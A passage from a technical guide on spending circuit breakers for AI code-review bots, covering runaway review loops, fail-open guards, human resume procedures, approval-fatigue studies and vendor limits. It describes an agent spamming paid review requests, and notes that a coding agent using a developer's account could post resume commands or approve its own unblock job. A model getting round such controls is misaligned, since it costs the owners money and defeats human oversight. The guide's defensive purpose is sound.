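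The last row of the table covers a way to cheat. If the gate opens when the money runs out, anyone who wants to avoid a review can use up the budget. Under the example team's $25 limit per pull request, that would take about 15 pushes, at the company's expense.

It can also happen by accident, which is probably more common. An agent that can't satisfy the bot will keep pushing commits until the breaker trips. If the gate then opens and the pull request merges automatically, the code that the bot objected to most often gets in without a review. Contrast Security's failed run still had seven blocking findings when it hit its limit. A tripped breaker should therefore never turn an earlier failure into a pass.

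Exhausting the budget can also cause the opposite problem. If one pull request uses up a limit shared by the whole organisation, a blocking gate will hold up everyone's work. A separate limit for each pull request contains both problems, provided it is reached well before the shared limit.

### Should a hard stop be the default?

The software developer Simon Willison thinks services that charge by use should stop at a hard spending limit by default. In *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, Willison (2026) argues that coding agents have made it very easy to start things that cost money, including calls to paid services. A warning email doesn't stop the spending if it arrives while the person is asleep.

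Willison expects most businesses and individuals would rather have their software return errors when it exceeds a budget than get a surprise bill of more than $10,000. He would let the rest, such as businesses that can't tolerate sudden errors, opt out with a clearly worded checkbox that makes them responsible for the charges.

Willison offers no data on what businesses prefer, and AWS's documentation partly supports the objection. It calls reaching a spend limit "a disruptive experience" and recommends the limits mainly for experiments and learning, or for production systems that can tolerate a brief pause. An online shop that goes offline during a sale could easily lose more than $10,000.

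The objection is fairly weak for review bots, though, because customers don't notice a paused review and developers can review each other's code as they did before. It becomes serious only when the merge gate depends on the bot, since a pause can then hold up a release. The case for a default cap is strong if there is a working override.

There is also some evidence that caps don't discourage use. Chandapillai and colleagues report that a hard cap for each engineer made Jamf's leadership more comfortable giving AI tools to more people. The post is by AWS and Jamf staff, who have reason to present the system well, but the claim is plausible because a manager can approve access more easily when they know the most it could cost.

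A default cap still has to be low enough to stop a runaway loop quickly. A monthly cap of $2,500 would have let aisaac's loop run for six hours if nothing had been spent yet that month. Willison's proposal would protect people who never thought about a limit, but teams with review bots would still need the shorter limits from the last section.

### Guards that let the work through

A stop can look correct and still fail when it is needed. In March 2026, Bob, an autonomous agent built with gptme, posted dozens of duplicate requests for paid reviews from Greptile, a commercial review bot. Bob later published two post-mortems, *Three Race Conditions and an Elegant Insight* (2026) and *How I Debugged My Own Spam* (2026).

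Greptile reviews a pull request when someone asks in a comment. Bob had a script that checked open pull requests every 30 minutes and requested reviews, with a guard that was supposed to prevent duplicates. On March 17 the agent posted 45 review requests, 34 on one pull request and 11 on another.

The guard counted earlier review requests by querying GitHub. When GitHub rejected a query because the script had made too many calls, the guard failed open. It recorded the count as zero and posted another request. The first fix was to change the default count from 0 to 99, so that a failed query would block the request.

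A script that runs every 30 minutes and posts once per run would post about eight comments in four hours, not 34, and the 11 comments on the other pull request came within 19 minutes. Something else must have been posting too, and the later incidents suggest what it was.

The next day the agent posted eight more duplicates on another pull request. Two of its sessions had checked for requests at nearly the same moment, found none, and both posted. Bob added a lock, but at first it covered only the posting and not the check before it, so several sessions could still pass the check together, and three more duplicates followed. Khan produced the same race condition with a shared budget.

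Then Bob found a second script that requested reviews without using the guard. Separately, Greptile acknowledged one pull request but never reviewed it. After 20 minutes, the guard treated the acknowledgement as out of date and allowed another request, which led to seven requests and no reviews. The fix was to give up after three attempts.

The most effective change came from Erik, the person overseeing the agent, who pointed out that Greptile reviews new pull requests automatically, which meant most of the agent's review requests had never been necessary. By the second post-mortem the system had gone 14 hours without a duplicate, which is a short time to judge it by. Neither post gives a cost. If all of the first 45 requests had produced reviews, they would have cost about $54 at Cloudflare's average price or $1,161 at aisaac's.

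A spending breaker can fail in the same ways. If it treats an unreadable total as zero, it will approve every review while its meter is down. Jamf's system avoids one version of this by charging any model missing from its price list at the highest price on the list, so a new model's usage isn't counted as free.

FivexL's kind of alarm may not stop the reviews if the meter fails. According to AWS re:Post's *Understanding CloudWatch Alarm Evaluation*, an alarm that stops receiving data normally goes into the "insufficient data" state, not the alarm state. A blocking function attached only to the alarm state therefore won't run. The team could make missing data trip the breaker too, but a bot that reviews nothing overnight also produces no data, so the breaker would trip every quiet night. A better check is to compare the meter with the log of review jobs. If the log shows ten reviews in the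 last hour and the meter shows no tokens, the meter is broken and the reviews should stop.

An alarm may also fail to trigger a second time. AWS's *Alarm actions* explains that an action such as FivexL's function runs only when the alarm changes state. If someone removes the deny policy while the last 24 hours of spending are still above the threshold, the alarm stays on, and nothing blocks a loop that starts again. Jamf's function recalculates from the day's total every 15 minutes and restores any restriction that should be there. A loop can still spend money between runs, which could cost about $104 at aisaac's rate.

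### A short test plan

Most of these faults show up only when the breaker is needed, so the team should trip it on purpose before relying on it, and again after any change to the model, prices or workflow.

1. **Check the meter.** Run one review, calculate its cost by hand from the token counts, and compare that with the breaker's figure. This catches the thousandfold error and missing cache tokens.
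2. **Check the action.** AWS's *SetAlarmState* describes a command that puts an alarm into any state temporarily and runs the attached action. Use it to confirm that the deny policy appears. It doesn't test the meter, because it skips the measurement.
3. **Trip it with real spending.** AWS re:Post suggests a limit of about $1 on a test profile. Start several reviews at once, so that a race has a chance to appear, and record how far the total passes the limit.
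4. **Take away the data.** Block the meter's connection or give it the wrong profile name while reviews are running. They should stop, or at least someone should get a warning within minutes.
5. **Try to get around it.** From the coding agent's account, try to remove the policy, edit the workflow, request a review by comment and set the required check to "success". Every attempt should fail.
6. **Try to merge.** During the pause, open a typo fix, a change to the login code and an urgent fix, and see whether the gate treats each one as planned. Include a pull request that already has a serious finding.
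7. **Trip it twice.** Lift the block while the total is still above the threshold, spend a little more, and make sure that the breaker stops the reviews again.

The third test should take place in a separate project or under a separate role. Otherwise a successful test will pause everyone's reviews.

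## Resuming after a pause

Once a breaker has stopped the reviews, a person can restart them, or they can restart automatically after a set time, at midnight, or at the start of the next billing period. FivexL chose to have a person do it so that the system wouldn't reset and run into the same problem again. Automatic restarts are useful because they don't require anyone to be awake.

### A person or a clock

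The example team's stack loop costs about $81 an hour and trips the $200 daily limit at 7:40 p.m. The table compares four ways of restarting after that trip and after two false alarms. The assumptions are that each automatic reset allows another $200, that a push restarts the loop straight away, that nobody is on duty at night, and that someone responds within 15 minutes during the day.

| What restarts the reviews | Real loop: further spending by 9 a.m. | False alarm at 11 p.m.: time without reviews | False alarm at 2 p.m. on a release day |
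|---|---|---|---|
| A person | $0 | 10 hours | 15 minutes |
| A one-hour timer | About $750 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Midnight | $200 | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| The next billing period | $0, unless it starts that night | Up to a month | Up to a month |

A timer is the worst of the four ways to resume a bot caught in a loop, because it keeps restarting the loop. At aisaac's rate of about $417 an hour, that would add roughly $1,800 by morning. During working hours, a person is also the fastest of the four. The main drawback of requiring a person is that a false alarm at night can leave the bot paused until morning, which matters only if someone needed the reviews before then.

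Let f be the share of night trips that are real loops, L the amount a loop would spend after an automatic reset, and W the cost of waiting for a person after a false alarm. Human resume is cheaper when

f × L > (1 − f) × W, or f > W ÷ (L + W)

If waiting for a person costs $100, requiring a person to resume the bot is better than using a timer when more than 12% of nighttime pauses are caused by real loops, and better than using the midnight reset when more than 33% are. A team that sets its limit just above its spending on its busiest legitimate day should have few false alarms, so its percentage of real loops will probably be well above both thresholds.

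If a blocked merge on the night before a release would cost the team $2,000, the timer is cheaper unless at least about 73% of trips are real. It would be better to put someone on call that night, which removes most of the wait and keeps the check. Another compromise is to allow one automatic restart with a small allowance, say $25, after which the breaker waits for a person. That pays for about 15 full reviews and limits any further waste from a loop to $25.

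### A balance that refilled itself

Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, describes a case in which reaching a spending limit did not alert anyone. Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, had been coding with Claude over a weekend, partly from his phone. He had set his prepaid token balance to refill by $1,000 from his card whenever it ran out. He learned what the weekend had cost when he happened to look at his usage dashboard during dinner.

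A prepaid balance is a crude circuit breaker because work stops when the balance runs out and resumes only when somebody pays. With automatic refilling, work continues without waiting for a person, and the $1,000 determines only how often the card is charged. A loop running at aisaac's rate from 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday would trigger about 26 refills.

Many of Jenkins's staff have limits and must ask for approval when they reach them, but he had exempted himself. He was taking part in the work, not running a review loop. He blames some of the waste on the agent's mistakes and some on conversations that drifted while he kept agreeing to more. His presence didn't help much when nothing made him stop and look at the total.

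A team that pays for a hosted bot from prepaid credit should check the automatic refill setting before building anything more elaborate. With refills turned off, the bot stops when the credit runs out and stays paused until a person adds more, although everything else that draws on the same balance stops too.

### What the notice should show

The person deciding whether to resume the bot may be reading on a phone, with no memory of the pull requests involved. A message that says only "Budget reached. Resume?" doesn't give them the information they need to decide. Approval prompts in coding agents often have this fault. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative design in its survey. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counts uninformative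 prompts as a factor in 31 of the 290 reports it examined. In one report, the command looked like a routine setup step, but approving it meant running whatever code the setup script contained.

For the example team's loop, a useful notice might read:

- Reviews paused in the payments repository at 7:40 p.m.
- $201 spent in the last 24 hours. The limit is $200, and a normal day costs $65.
- $136 of that since 6 p.m., on 81 reviews of eight stacked pull requests, about ten rounds each.
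- One coding agent session, using a developer's account, made every push.
- Last human action: a developer opened the stack at 5:50 p.m.
- Serious findings open: nine after the first round, eleven now.
- Resuming now would start eight reviews, for about $13.

The spending figures explain why the breaker tripped, but they would look much the same on a busy day. The last human action and the count of open findings point to a loop, because no person has touched the work for almost two hours and it isn't getting closer to done.

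The notice shouldn't recommend whether to resume the bot. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns of anchoring, people's tendency to agree with an AI system's decision when they see it before forming their own. If the team wants a model to write a diagnosis, the diagnosis should appear below the facts. The "resume" button shouldn't be highlighted by default.

### Finding the cause and choosing what to do

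The person resuming the bot can start by checking the last human action. If people were pushing and commenting until the limit paused the bot, the team was probably just busy. Otherwise, dividing the spending by the number of reviews shows whether the reviews were unusually expensive or unusually numerous. Expensive reviews suggest a change of model or price, or a session that read far too much. If there were too many reviews, the next step is to compare the findings from the first round with those from the latest.

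A person deciding whether to resume the bot may not learn enough by asking the pull request's author about the change. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of developers at a large software company. Of those who compared reviewing now with reviewing before AI-assisted coding, 49% said authors were more often unable to explain a change, and 26% said less often. The breaker's log may contain more information about what the agent did than the author can provide.

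| What the log shows | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The same finding returns after every fix | The bot and the agent disagree, or their instructions conflict | Settle the finding or correct the instructions, then resume |
| Each fix sets off reviews along a whole stack | Every-push reviews on stacked pull requests | Change the trigger mode or collect the fixes into one push, then resume |
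| One pull request accounts for most of the spending | A loop confined to that pull request | Resume the others and keep that one paused |
| Many pull requests, few rounds each, people active | A busy day | Grant a fixed extra amount |
| New, real bugs in every round | Difficult code | Ask whether anyone needs it. If not, close the pull request |

Any extra budget should have a fixed amount, an expiry and a named purpose. The 12-review refactor from release week costs $61 against a $25 limit, so it could be covered by a $40 grant that applies only to that pull request and expires at the end of the day. Raising the limit is quicker, but people forget to lower it again, and the next time the bot gets stuck in a loop it can spend more before it pauses.

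Repairs to a stack should happen while reviews are still off, because otherwise the rebase pays for another round of them.

### Clearing the trip and restarting the work

Designers of industrial machinery solved a similar problem long ago. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops (ISO 13850), requires the stop to hold until a person deliberately resets it. The reset "shall not initiate machine start up", so someone must start the machine separately. Another clause, which the switch manufacturer IDEC quotes, requires a machine's instructions to tell the user to inspect the machinery for the cause of the stop before releasing the switch.

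After a spending breaker trips, a person can resume reviews by inspecting, resetting and starting, in that order. Resetting the breaker removes the deny policy and sets the new allowance, but doesn't start any reviews. A second command starts reviews of the pull requests it names. If one command does both, the queued reviews run as soon as the policy is removed, and a coding agent may push again while the person is still changing the trigger mode.

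The comparison is limited because the machine rule protects people who may have their hands inside, while an unwanted review costs a few dollars. But the second step takes only a few seconds, and it prevents the easiest mistake, which is accidentally restarting everything by lifting the block to look around.

Two other machine safety practices could also apply to review bots. According to Pilz's *When the emergency stop is operated on a machine*, an operator may reset a stop only at the device that triggered it, not from a central control room. A "resume all" button for a whole organisation would let someone restart the bots without inspecting each one. IDEC describes switches that take a padlock from each worker in the danger zone, so that nobody can restart the machine until every worker has removed their own. Similarly, anyone investigating a paused bot could place a hold that keeps it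 paused until they remove it.

ISO also forbids using an emergency stop in place of other safeguards. A team with a working breaker likewise still needs its limits on the number of rounds and the size of a review.

### The backlog and a trial run

The breaker can trip again as soon as someone lifts the block. With a rolling 24-hour limit, the example team's total at 9 the next morning is still about $201, so the first review would pause the bots again. Resetting the counter to zero fixes that but lets a looping bot spend another $200. A separate allowance that starts when the bots resume is safer. The team might allow $80 for the rest of the day, with $65 for normal work and $15 for catching up.

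Running all 40 saved reviews from the earlier example's backlog of missed pushes would cost this team about $67, leaving $13 of its allowance. That would last less than two hours of ordinary work, and the breaker would then trip for the second time in a day, even without a loop. Keeping only the newest push for each pull request would leave eight reviews, which would cost about $13 and fit within the allowance.

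Even those eight reviews can restart the loop if the repair didn't work, and a stack loop would spend $80 in about an hour. A limited trial run finds out for less:

1. Choose the pull request that went through the most rounds, and keep reviews off for all the others.
2. Allow it three reviews, which cost about $5 at Cloudflare's full-tier average or $77 at aisaac's.
3. Let the coding agent answer the findings as usual.
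4. Read the results. The serious findings should be fewer each time, and none should repeat one that the agent has already tried to fix.

A single review can't serve as the test, because it would succeed even if the bot were still looping. The test has to include at least one cycle of review, fix and second review, and a person has to judge the result.

If the trial goes well, the team should release the rest of the stack from the bottom up, turning on reviews for each pull request only after the one beneath it has stopped changing. In the earlier model, if half of all reviews lead to a fix, this cuts the expected number of reviews for a stack of eight from 510 to 16. Reviewing the stack takes longer, though, because the reviews no longer run in parallel.

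### Proof that a person resumed

The obvious way to resume a paused bot is to post a comment such as "/resume" on the pull request, with a check that the commenter has the right role. OpenWrt, an open-source operating system for routers, uses this kind of check to start reviews. The job in its *Claude Code Review* workflow runs when an owner, member or collaborator account posts a comment containing "/claude".

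The check identifies an account, which a coding agent such as Claude Code may also be using. According to Mercer, Claude Code ends its replies with a line labelling them as the agent's. That line includes a link with "/claude" in its address. A routine reply from the agent would therefore meet OpenWrt's condition even if nobody meant to request a review, though the program that runs next may check the phrase more strictly.

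A breaker can check for the label to ignore an agent's ordinary replies, but a missing label doesn't prove that a person wrote the comment, because an agent posting through a command-line tool could leave the label out. Giving the agent its own account is better. Anthropic describes sessions that open pull requests under Claude's own GitHub identity, and a breaker can refuse commands from such an account. This works only if the agent can't also use a developer's login.

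The resume command therefore needs some authority that the agent lacks. GitHub's "environments", which are named targets for jobs with their own secrets and approval rules, offer a ready-made version:

1. The team stores the credential that removes the deny policy as a secret in a protected environment.
2. It names the people who may approve jobs there. GitHub allows up to six users or teams, and one approval is enough.
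3. It turns on the setting that prevents whoever started a job from approving it.
4. Someone starts the resume job, and a second person approves it. GitHub releases the secret to the job only after the approval.

An agent working through a developer's account could start this job but couldn't approve it from the same account. However, if a colleague starts the job and the agent's developer is on the list of approvers, the agent could approve it as that developer. The list should therefore contain only accounts that no agent uses. GitHub also has a way to bypass these rules and force a waiting job through, so the team needs to restrict that too.

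A small team that may not have a second person available can get similar assurance from a hardware security key that somebody has to touch. Either way, the log should record who resumed the bot, how much spending they allowed and why. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and only 20% said they logged or audited what the agents did.

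### Do people read before they approve?

All of this shows that a person acted, but the person may have pressed the button without reading the notice. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of respondents often approved at least one type of coding agent action without close review, as did 61% of those who reviewed code carefully. The figure was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, compared with 43% among those who didn't, so a team that has already lost $10,000 to a loop can't assume that it will be more careful next time.

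Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so Anthropic also gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and changed one prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it, which is very low for a command chosen to look dangerous. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was arguing for an automated check that would replace most prompts.

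Heavy workloads make reviewers more likely to approve quickly. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers with heavy review loads and then collected 2,590 survey responses. Since AI-assisted coding arrived, 56% of respondents had found it harder to keep up with the volume of reviews, and 22% had found it easier. Code review was more mentally draining than before for 56%, and 53% had less patience for it. More than a third said that at least half the time they didn't review as thoroughly as they wanted to, and one interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs". These are self-reports from one company, and the survey's response rate was 9%.

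A paused bot adds to that load, because colleagues have to do its reviews. Among respondents asked about AI help with reviews, 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% thought it had made them faster. The person reading the notice therefore has a long queue and a button that appears to shorten it by resuming the bot. However, developers who used AI for reviewing reported no less difficulty keeping up, perhaps because those with the longest queues were the most likely to try it.

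The usual argument is that people will check carefully before resuming a paused bot, because a spending limit trips only a few times a year and gives the reason, while a coding agent may ask for permission a hundred times a day. Some of the evidence supports this. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so repetition does seem to make people less careful. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 33.6% of the practitioners surveyed said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, but 63.6% said they check unexpected ones more carefully. A pause caused by a spending limit should nearly always be unexpected, so it may get this closer check.

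The kind of request seems to matter at least as much. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes and 3% of its permission prompts. A resume notice is closer to a plan, since the person responding decides where the work should go next. Users may reject a plan only because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't show that they catch mistakes. Wu and colleagues also found that developers who inspect diffs were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action, possibly because a diff gives them something specific to check.

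Asking for approval less often is a weaker defence on its own. Even at the start of a session, Anthropic's testers missed more than four out of five dangerous commands. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond what they had asked for. One group approved all 18 actions individually. Another first set rules for when the assistant should ask, which cut the prompts to about 11. When the assistant asked to overstep, the second group approved 67% of the requests, compared with 40% in the first group.

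That comparison is imperfect because people who had chosen "never" for a category didn't see its prompts. Eleven prompts in a session of about ten minutes is also frequent compared with how often a breaker trips. But the result is still evidence against the idea that fewer prompts automatically get more attention. None of these studies covered people resuming a bot after a spending pause, so the reply is plausible but unproven.

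A team can design for the possibility that it is wrong. If a person recognises a loop with probability q at each trip, and each mistaken resume grants G dollars, the expected waste before someone catches it is

G × (1 − q) ÷ q

The table uses Anthropic's two refusal rates and its plan rejection rate as stand-ins for q, since nobody has measured the real one.

| Chance of catching the loop at each trip | $25 per resume | $80 per resume | $200 per resume |
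|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $475 | $1,520 | $3,800 |
| 17% | $122 | $391 | $976 |
| 39% | $39 | $125 | $313 |

Adding only a small amount to the budget at each resume keeps wasted spending tolerable even when people barely read the pause notices. The formula treats each pause as independent of earlier ones, but a third notice about the same pull request in one evening should be harder to ignore. The team can make careless approval less likely by requiring a different person to approve the second resume.

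The team should also check the log rather than rely on asking people how careful they are. In a preliminary study with 12 participants, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users could describe having paid less attention to an AI system but might not notice it while it was happening. If the log shows that every trip ended in a full resume within 20 seconds, the reset is effectively automatic, even though a person performs it.

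## What current review services do at their limits

Most commercial review services have some kind of limit, but very few combine a dollar threshold, an automatic stop and a restart that needs a person. The table compares the services as of late 2026. "Unclear" marks behaviour that buyers should test before relying on it.

| Service | What it limits | Does work stop? | What the pull request shows | Merge gate | What restarts the work |
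|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Ship (beta) | Spending | Unclear for the agent that pushes fixes | Unclear | Depends on the team's approval policy | Unclear |
| Claude Code Review | The organisation's monthly spending on reviews | Yes | One comment | The bot's check never blocks merging | The next billing period, or an administrator who raises the cap |
| CodeRabbit's pause | Reviewed commits per pull request, five by default | Yes, on that pull request | Unclear | Unclear | A comment |
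| CodeRabbit's rate limit | Reviews per developer identity | Yes, for a while | A passing check | Opens | The clock |
| GitHub Copilot code review | Spending, through GitHub's budgets | Yes, if the budget is a hard cap | Unclear | Unclear | A new month or a higher budget |
| Copilot command-line session | AI credits in one session | Yes, after the current response | Nothing | No effect | The user, or the next scripted run |
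| Cursor Bugbot | Automatic fixes, three per pull request in 24 hours | Only the fixes | Unclear | Unclear | The clock |
| Kodus | Nothing; it sends spending alerts | No | No change | No effect | Nothing stopped |
| Harness | Nothing; it has no hard limits | No | No change | No effect | Nothing stopped |

### Claude Ship

Claude Ship, which Anthropic launched in beta on November 23, 2026, combines code review and automated fixes in one product. *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) describes an agent called PR Steward that pushes fixes for failed checks, merge conflicts and review comments, including comments from Anthropic's own Code Review. Anthropic ran only the review bot in aisaac's loop, so running both the reviewer and the fixer puts it in a much better position to recognise a loop and stop it.

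Claude Ship appears to let administrators set spending limits. AlternativeTo's *Claude Ship adds AI pull request reviews, fixes and approvals* (2026) reports these limits but doesn't explain what they pause or who can resume the work. Anthropic's August documentation for Code Review explains both for reviews, but it predates Claude Ship. Reviews probably still follow those rules, which let them restart on a set date. It is unclear whether a limit also stops PR Steward.

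A team can test what happens at the limit by setting it to $30, which pays for one or two reviews at Anthropic's average price, and opening a pull request with a failing test and a few obvious bugs. Once spending reaches the limit, the team can see whether PR Steward keeps pushing, and then check which accounts can lift the limit.

The manual controls are clearer. A developer can comment "@claude stop" to stop PR Steward from working on a pull request. After every push, PR Steward also posts what it changed and how to undo it, which helps someone who finds the loop late. Neither feature responds to spending, so neither helps when nobody is watching.

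A limit on the hosted agents may also fail to cover the /ship command, which runs in a developer's own session. Osmani explains that /ship works even before an administrator has turned on any of Claude Ship's agents. By default, it reads comments from Anthropic's GitHub app, so a loop with Anthropic's own bot needs no extra setup. A developer has to name any other review bot before /ship will read its comments.

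Anthropic is offering eligible Enterprise customers at least $10,000 in Claude Ship credits, which they must use within 30 days of claiming them. aisaac's loop cost about $10,000 in a day. Teams should set their spending limits before claiming the credits, because it is easy to ignore the bill until free credits run out.

### Merging while Claude's reviews are paused

Claude Ship's third agent, Claude Approvals, reads a policy file in the repository and decides how many people have to approve a change. According to Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, the agent's check blocks a merge only if the team makes it a required check on GitHub. The policy can also let Claude approve changes itself, but such a rule doesn't start a review. During a spending pause, Claude could therefore approve an unreviewed change.

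Anthropic offers a setup in which Claude approves a pull request only when Code Review passes. A team that wants to use Claude Approvals as a merge gate should choose this setup, then test it with a pull request that the bot didn't review for lack of budget. The team should also require at least one human approval, because otherwise a bot's pull request can merge without anyone having looked at it.

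Adding the policy file can stop reviews even when no spending limit is reached. ryanvale (2026), in *Claude Approvals 的 observe 模式，不等於零副作用*, warns that automatic reviews usually stop on pull requests whose changed files all fall under the policy, unless the matching rule names Code Review. This happens even in "observe" mode, which reports what the policy would decide without enforcing it. A team whose review bill falls after adding the file could mistakenly think the new approval process made reviews cheaper.

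### Claude Code Review's monthly cap

Anthropic's average price of $15 to $25 per review dates from the research preview of Code Review. The service is now generally available and has Quick, Standard and Deep levels, so the average for a team's own repositories, shown in the admin settings, is a better guide to what the team will pay.

A single review can cost more than a developer's day of coding with Claude. Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* puts the average cost of Claude Code at around $13 per developer per active day in large companies, and below $30 for 90% of users. A limit based on what developers spend on coding would be far too low for a repository with frequent reviews.

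An administrator can set a monthly cap on the organisation's review spending. When spending reaches the cap, the bot skips new reviews and posts one comment on the pull request explaining why. Reviews resume when the next billing period starts, or as soon as an administrator raises the cap. Anthropic's *Claude Code Docs*, an index from November, still lists help for a review that was "skipped for budget", so the budget stop evidently remained after the move to general availability.

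The pause lasts longer if a loop uses up the cap early in the month. If this happens on the third, the team may have no reviews for four weeks, which puts pressure on the administrator to raise the cap quickly.

A loop near the end of the billing period barely pauses. Suppose a team has spent $1,400 of its $2,500 cap by the last evening. A loop at aisaac's rate would spend the remaining $1,100 in under three hours. If an agent pushes again after midnight, the loop could spend the next month's $2,500 by about six in the morning. The team would have lost $3,600 overnight and would start the month with no review budget.

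The cap covers the whole organisation, so one repository can use up everyone's reviews. An administrator can turn reviews off for that repository. This is a better pause than manual mode, which still lets anyone with collaborator access start a review with a comment, or comment "@claude review always" to turn on reviews for every later push to that pull request. A coding agent that uses a developer's account may be able to post either comment.

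Code Review always reports its check as neutral, so the check doesn't block merging. Anthropic suggests that teams who want to block merges based on findings write a script to read the number of serious findings from the check's output. That script needs to distinguish a review that found nothing from one that didn't complete. If a review times out, for example, the check still finishes as neutral but the bot posts no findings, so a script that treats a missing number as zero would let the change through.

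It is less certain what happens to the commits the bot skipped. Anthropic says that when its caps on individual members cause a pause, no work is queued for later. If Code Review works the same way, the team won't face an expensive backlog when the cap resets, but the skipped commits won't be reviewed unless somebody pushes again or requests a review. The team should therefore keep a list of them.

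Anthropic charges for Code Review through usage credits, and an organisation's owners can limit each member's credits. According to Anthropic, reaching that limit pauses the member's credits until the end of the month. An approved request can lift the limit and restart work earlier. This works well for a developer who needs a little more, but the developer's limit may not cover reviews of pushes by their agent.

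### Limits on commits and fixes

By default, CodeRabbit pauses automatic reviews of a pull request after five reviewed commits, until someone posts a comment to resume them. This is the most useful built-in protection against a loop on a single pull request. Most ordinary pull requests should finish before reaching that limit.

CodeRabbit bases its pause on the number of commits instead of dollars spent, and applies it to each pull request separately. In a stack of eight pull requests, it could run 40 reviews before all eight were paused. At aisaac's average price, those reviews would cost about $1,032, which is roughly a tenth of what aisaac lost but five times the example team's daily limit. A separate daily limit could stop the spending much sooner.

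A resume comment doesn't prove that a person posted it. The team should check that CodeRabbit refuses the command from its agents' accounts.

CodeRabbit also limits how many reviews each developer identity can have in a given time. Giving each agent its own account weakens this limit, because ten accounts get ten allowances. If the agents all use one developer's account, they can use up its allowance before the developer gets a review. Separate accounts are still the better choice, but the team then needs its own limit on their combined reviews.

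CodeRabbit reports a passing check when someone reaches the rate limit. If merging depends only on that check, an agent that has used up its allowance can get its next push merged without a review. A second required check should confirm that CodeRabbit reviewed the latest commit.

Cursor's Bugbot allows three automatic fixes per pull request in 24 hours, which stops Cursor's fixing agent from responding to Bugbot's reviews indefinitely. A stack of eight pull requests could still receive 24 fixes a day, and fixes resume automatically the next day. The limit also doesn't apply to fixes from another company's agent, so a loop between Bugbot and Claude Code, for example, could continue.

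Cursor's billing can make the cost of such a loop hard to spot. In *Grok Bot gives no warning before weekly usage spills into paid On-Demand*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a customer complains about Grok Bot, another of the company's agents. Once it has used its weekly allowance, Cursor charges further use to a shared pool if the customer has turned that pool on. Cursor's staff confirmed that the dashboard doesn't break the pool down by product, and recommended setting a spending limit on it. A limit also makes sense for a Bugbot customer whose reviews draw on the same pool, although another product could then use up the money meant for reviews.

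### GitHub Copilot's budgets and session limits

GitHub has charged for Copilot code review by use since June 2026, and it later changed the default review tier. A new default can change the cost of every review even if a team hasn't changed its settings, so teams should compare their average cost per review before and after the switch.

GitHub's main control on this spending is a budget, which can either send alerts or stop usage. For Code Quality, a separate product that uses the same AI credits, every budget is a hard cap that customers can't turn off. A Copilot customer should check that the budget covering code reviews is set to stop usage.

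GitHub describes one type of budget that covers everything paid for with AI credits and another that covers a single product. With the broad type, a review loop could cut off developers' other AI tools. A single-product budget would prevent that, provided GitHub offers one for code reviews.

Copilot's session limits work differently, and they come surprisingly close to a complete circuit breaker. A session here is one run of Copilot's coding agent from the command line. GitHub's *Set AI credit session limits in Copilot CLI and SDK* (2026) describes them as a soft cap, because GitHub learns the cost of a response only after the model returns it:

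1. The user sets a limit in AI credits, which GitHub prices at one cent each.
2. The agent works until its spending reaches the limit, and finishes any response already under way.
3. In an interactive session, Copilot asks the user to raise or change the limit.
4. If the user agrees, the agent continues from where it stopped.

This limit pauses the coding agent at a cost threshold until a person resumes it, but it doesn't cover the reviews, which may cost much more. Suppose each fix costs $1 in credits and triggers one review at aisaac's average of $25.81. A session limit of $20 would then allow 20 fixes and about $516 in reviews. If every fix went to the bottom of a stack of eight and triggered eight reviews, the reviews would cost about $4,130.

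When a script runs the agent, there is also no step where a person resumes it. The run ends at the limit, but the limit doesn't stop the script from starting another. If each review comment starts a new run with a limit of 500 credits, 50 comments can cost $250, not counting reviews. The script needs to keep its own spending total across runs.

### Services that only warn

Kodus sends spending alerts but doesn't stop reviews, and Harness has no hard limits either. Customers who want reviews to stop at a limit have to arrange that themselves. If the bot uses the customer's own model account, the customer can set a hard limit with the model provider. If the vendor pays for the model calls, the customer can only keep reviews from starting, by turning off automatic reviews or blocking the coding agent's pushes.

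### Limits at the model provider

A team that runs its own bot, or supplies the account for a commercial one, can also set a spending limit on the account the bot uses. These limits are useful backstops, but most reset automatically on a set date.

| Limit | What it covers | What happens at the limit | What restarts the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spending alert | An organisation or project | Only a message | Nothing stopped |
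| OpenAI hard limit | A project | API requests fail | A new month or a higher limit |
| Anthropic API limit | An organisation or one of its workspaces | API requests fail | The date in the error message, or a higher limit |
| Anthropic's company gateway | Each developer, by day, week or month | The gateway refuses requests | The reset time, or an administrator |
| AWS spend limit | A whole project | AWS pauses the project | The next month, or an owner who raises the limit |
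| Google Cloud spend cap | One service in one project | New use stops | The next month, or someone with permission to change the cap |

OpenAI's spending alerts are easy to confuse with its hard spending limit. According to Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026), an alert doesn't stop any requests, and the hard limit is a separate option in the project's settings. A new project limit comes with an alert at 100%, which arrives when requests are already starting to fail, so the team should add an earlier one.

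On Anthropic's API, a workspace with no limit of its own can spend up to the organisation's limit. A review bot should therefore have its own workspace with a much lower limit. Otherwise, a bot stuck in a loop could use up the money for everything else the company runs on Claude.

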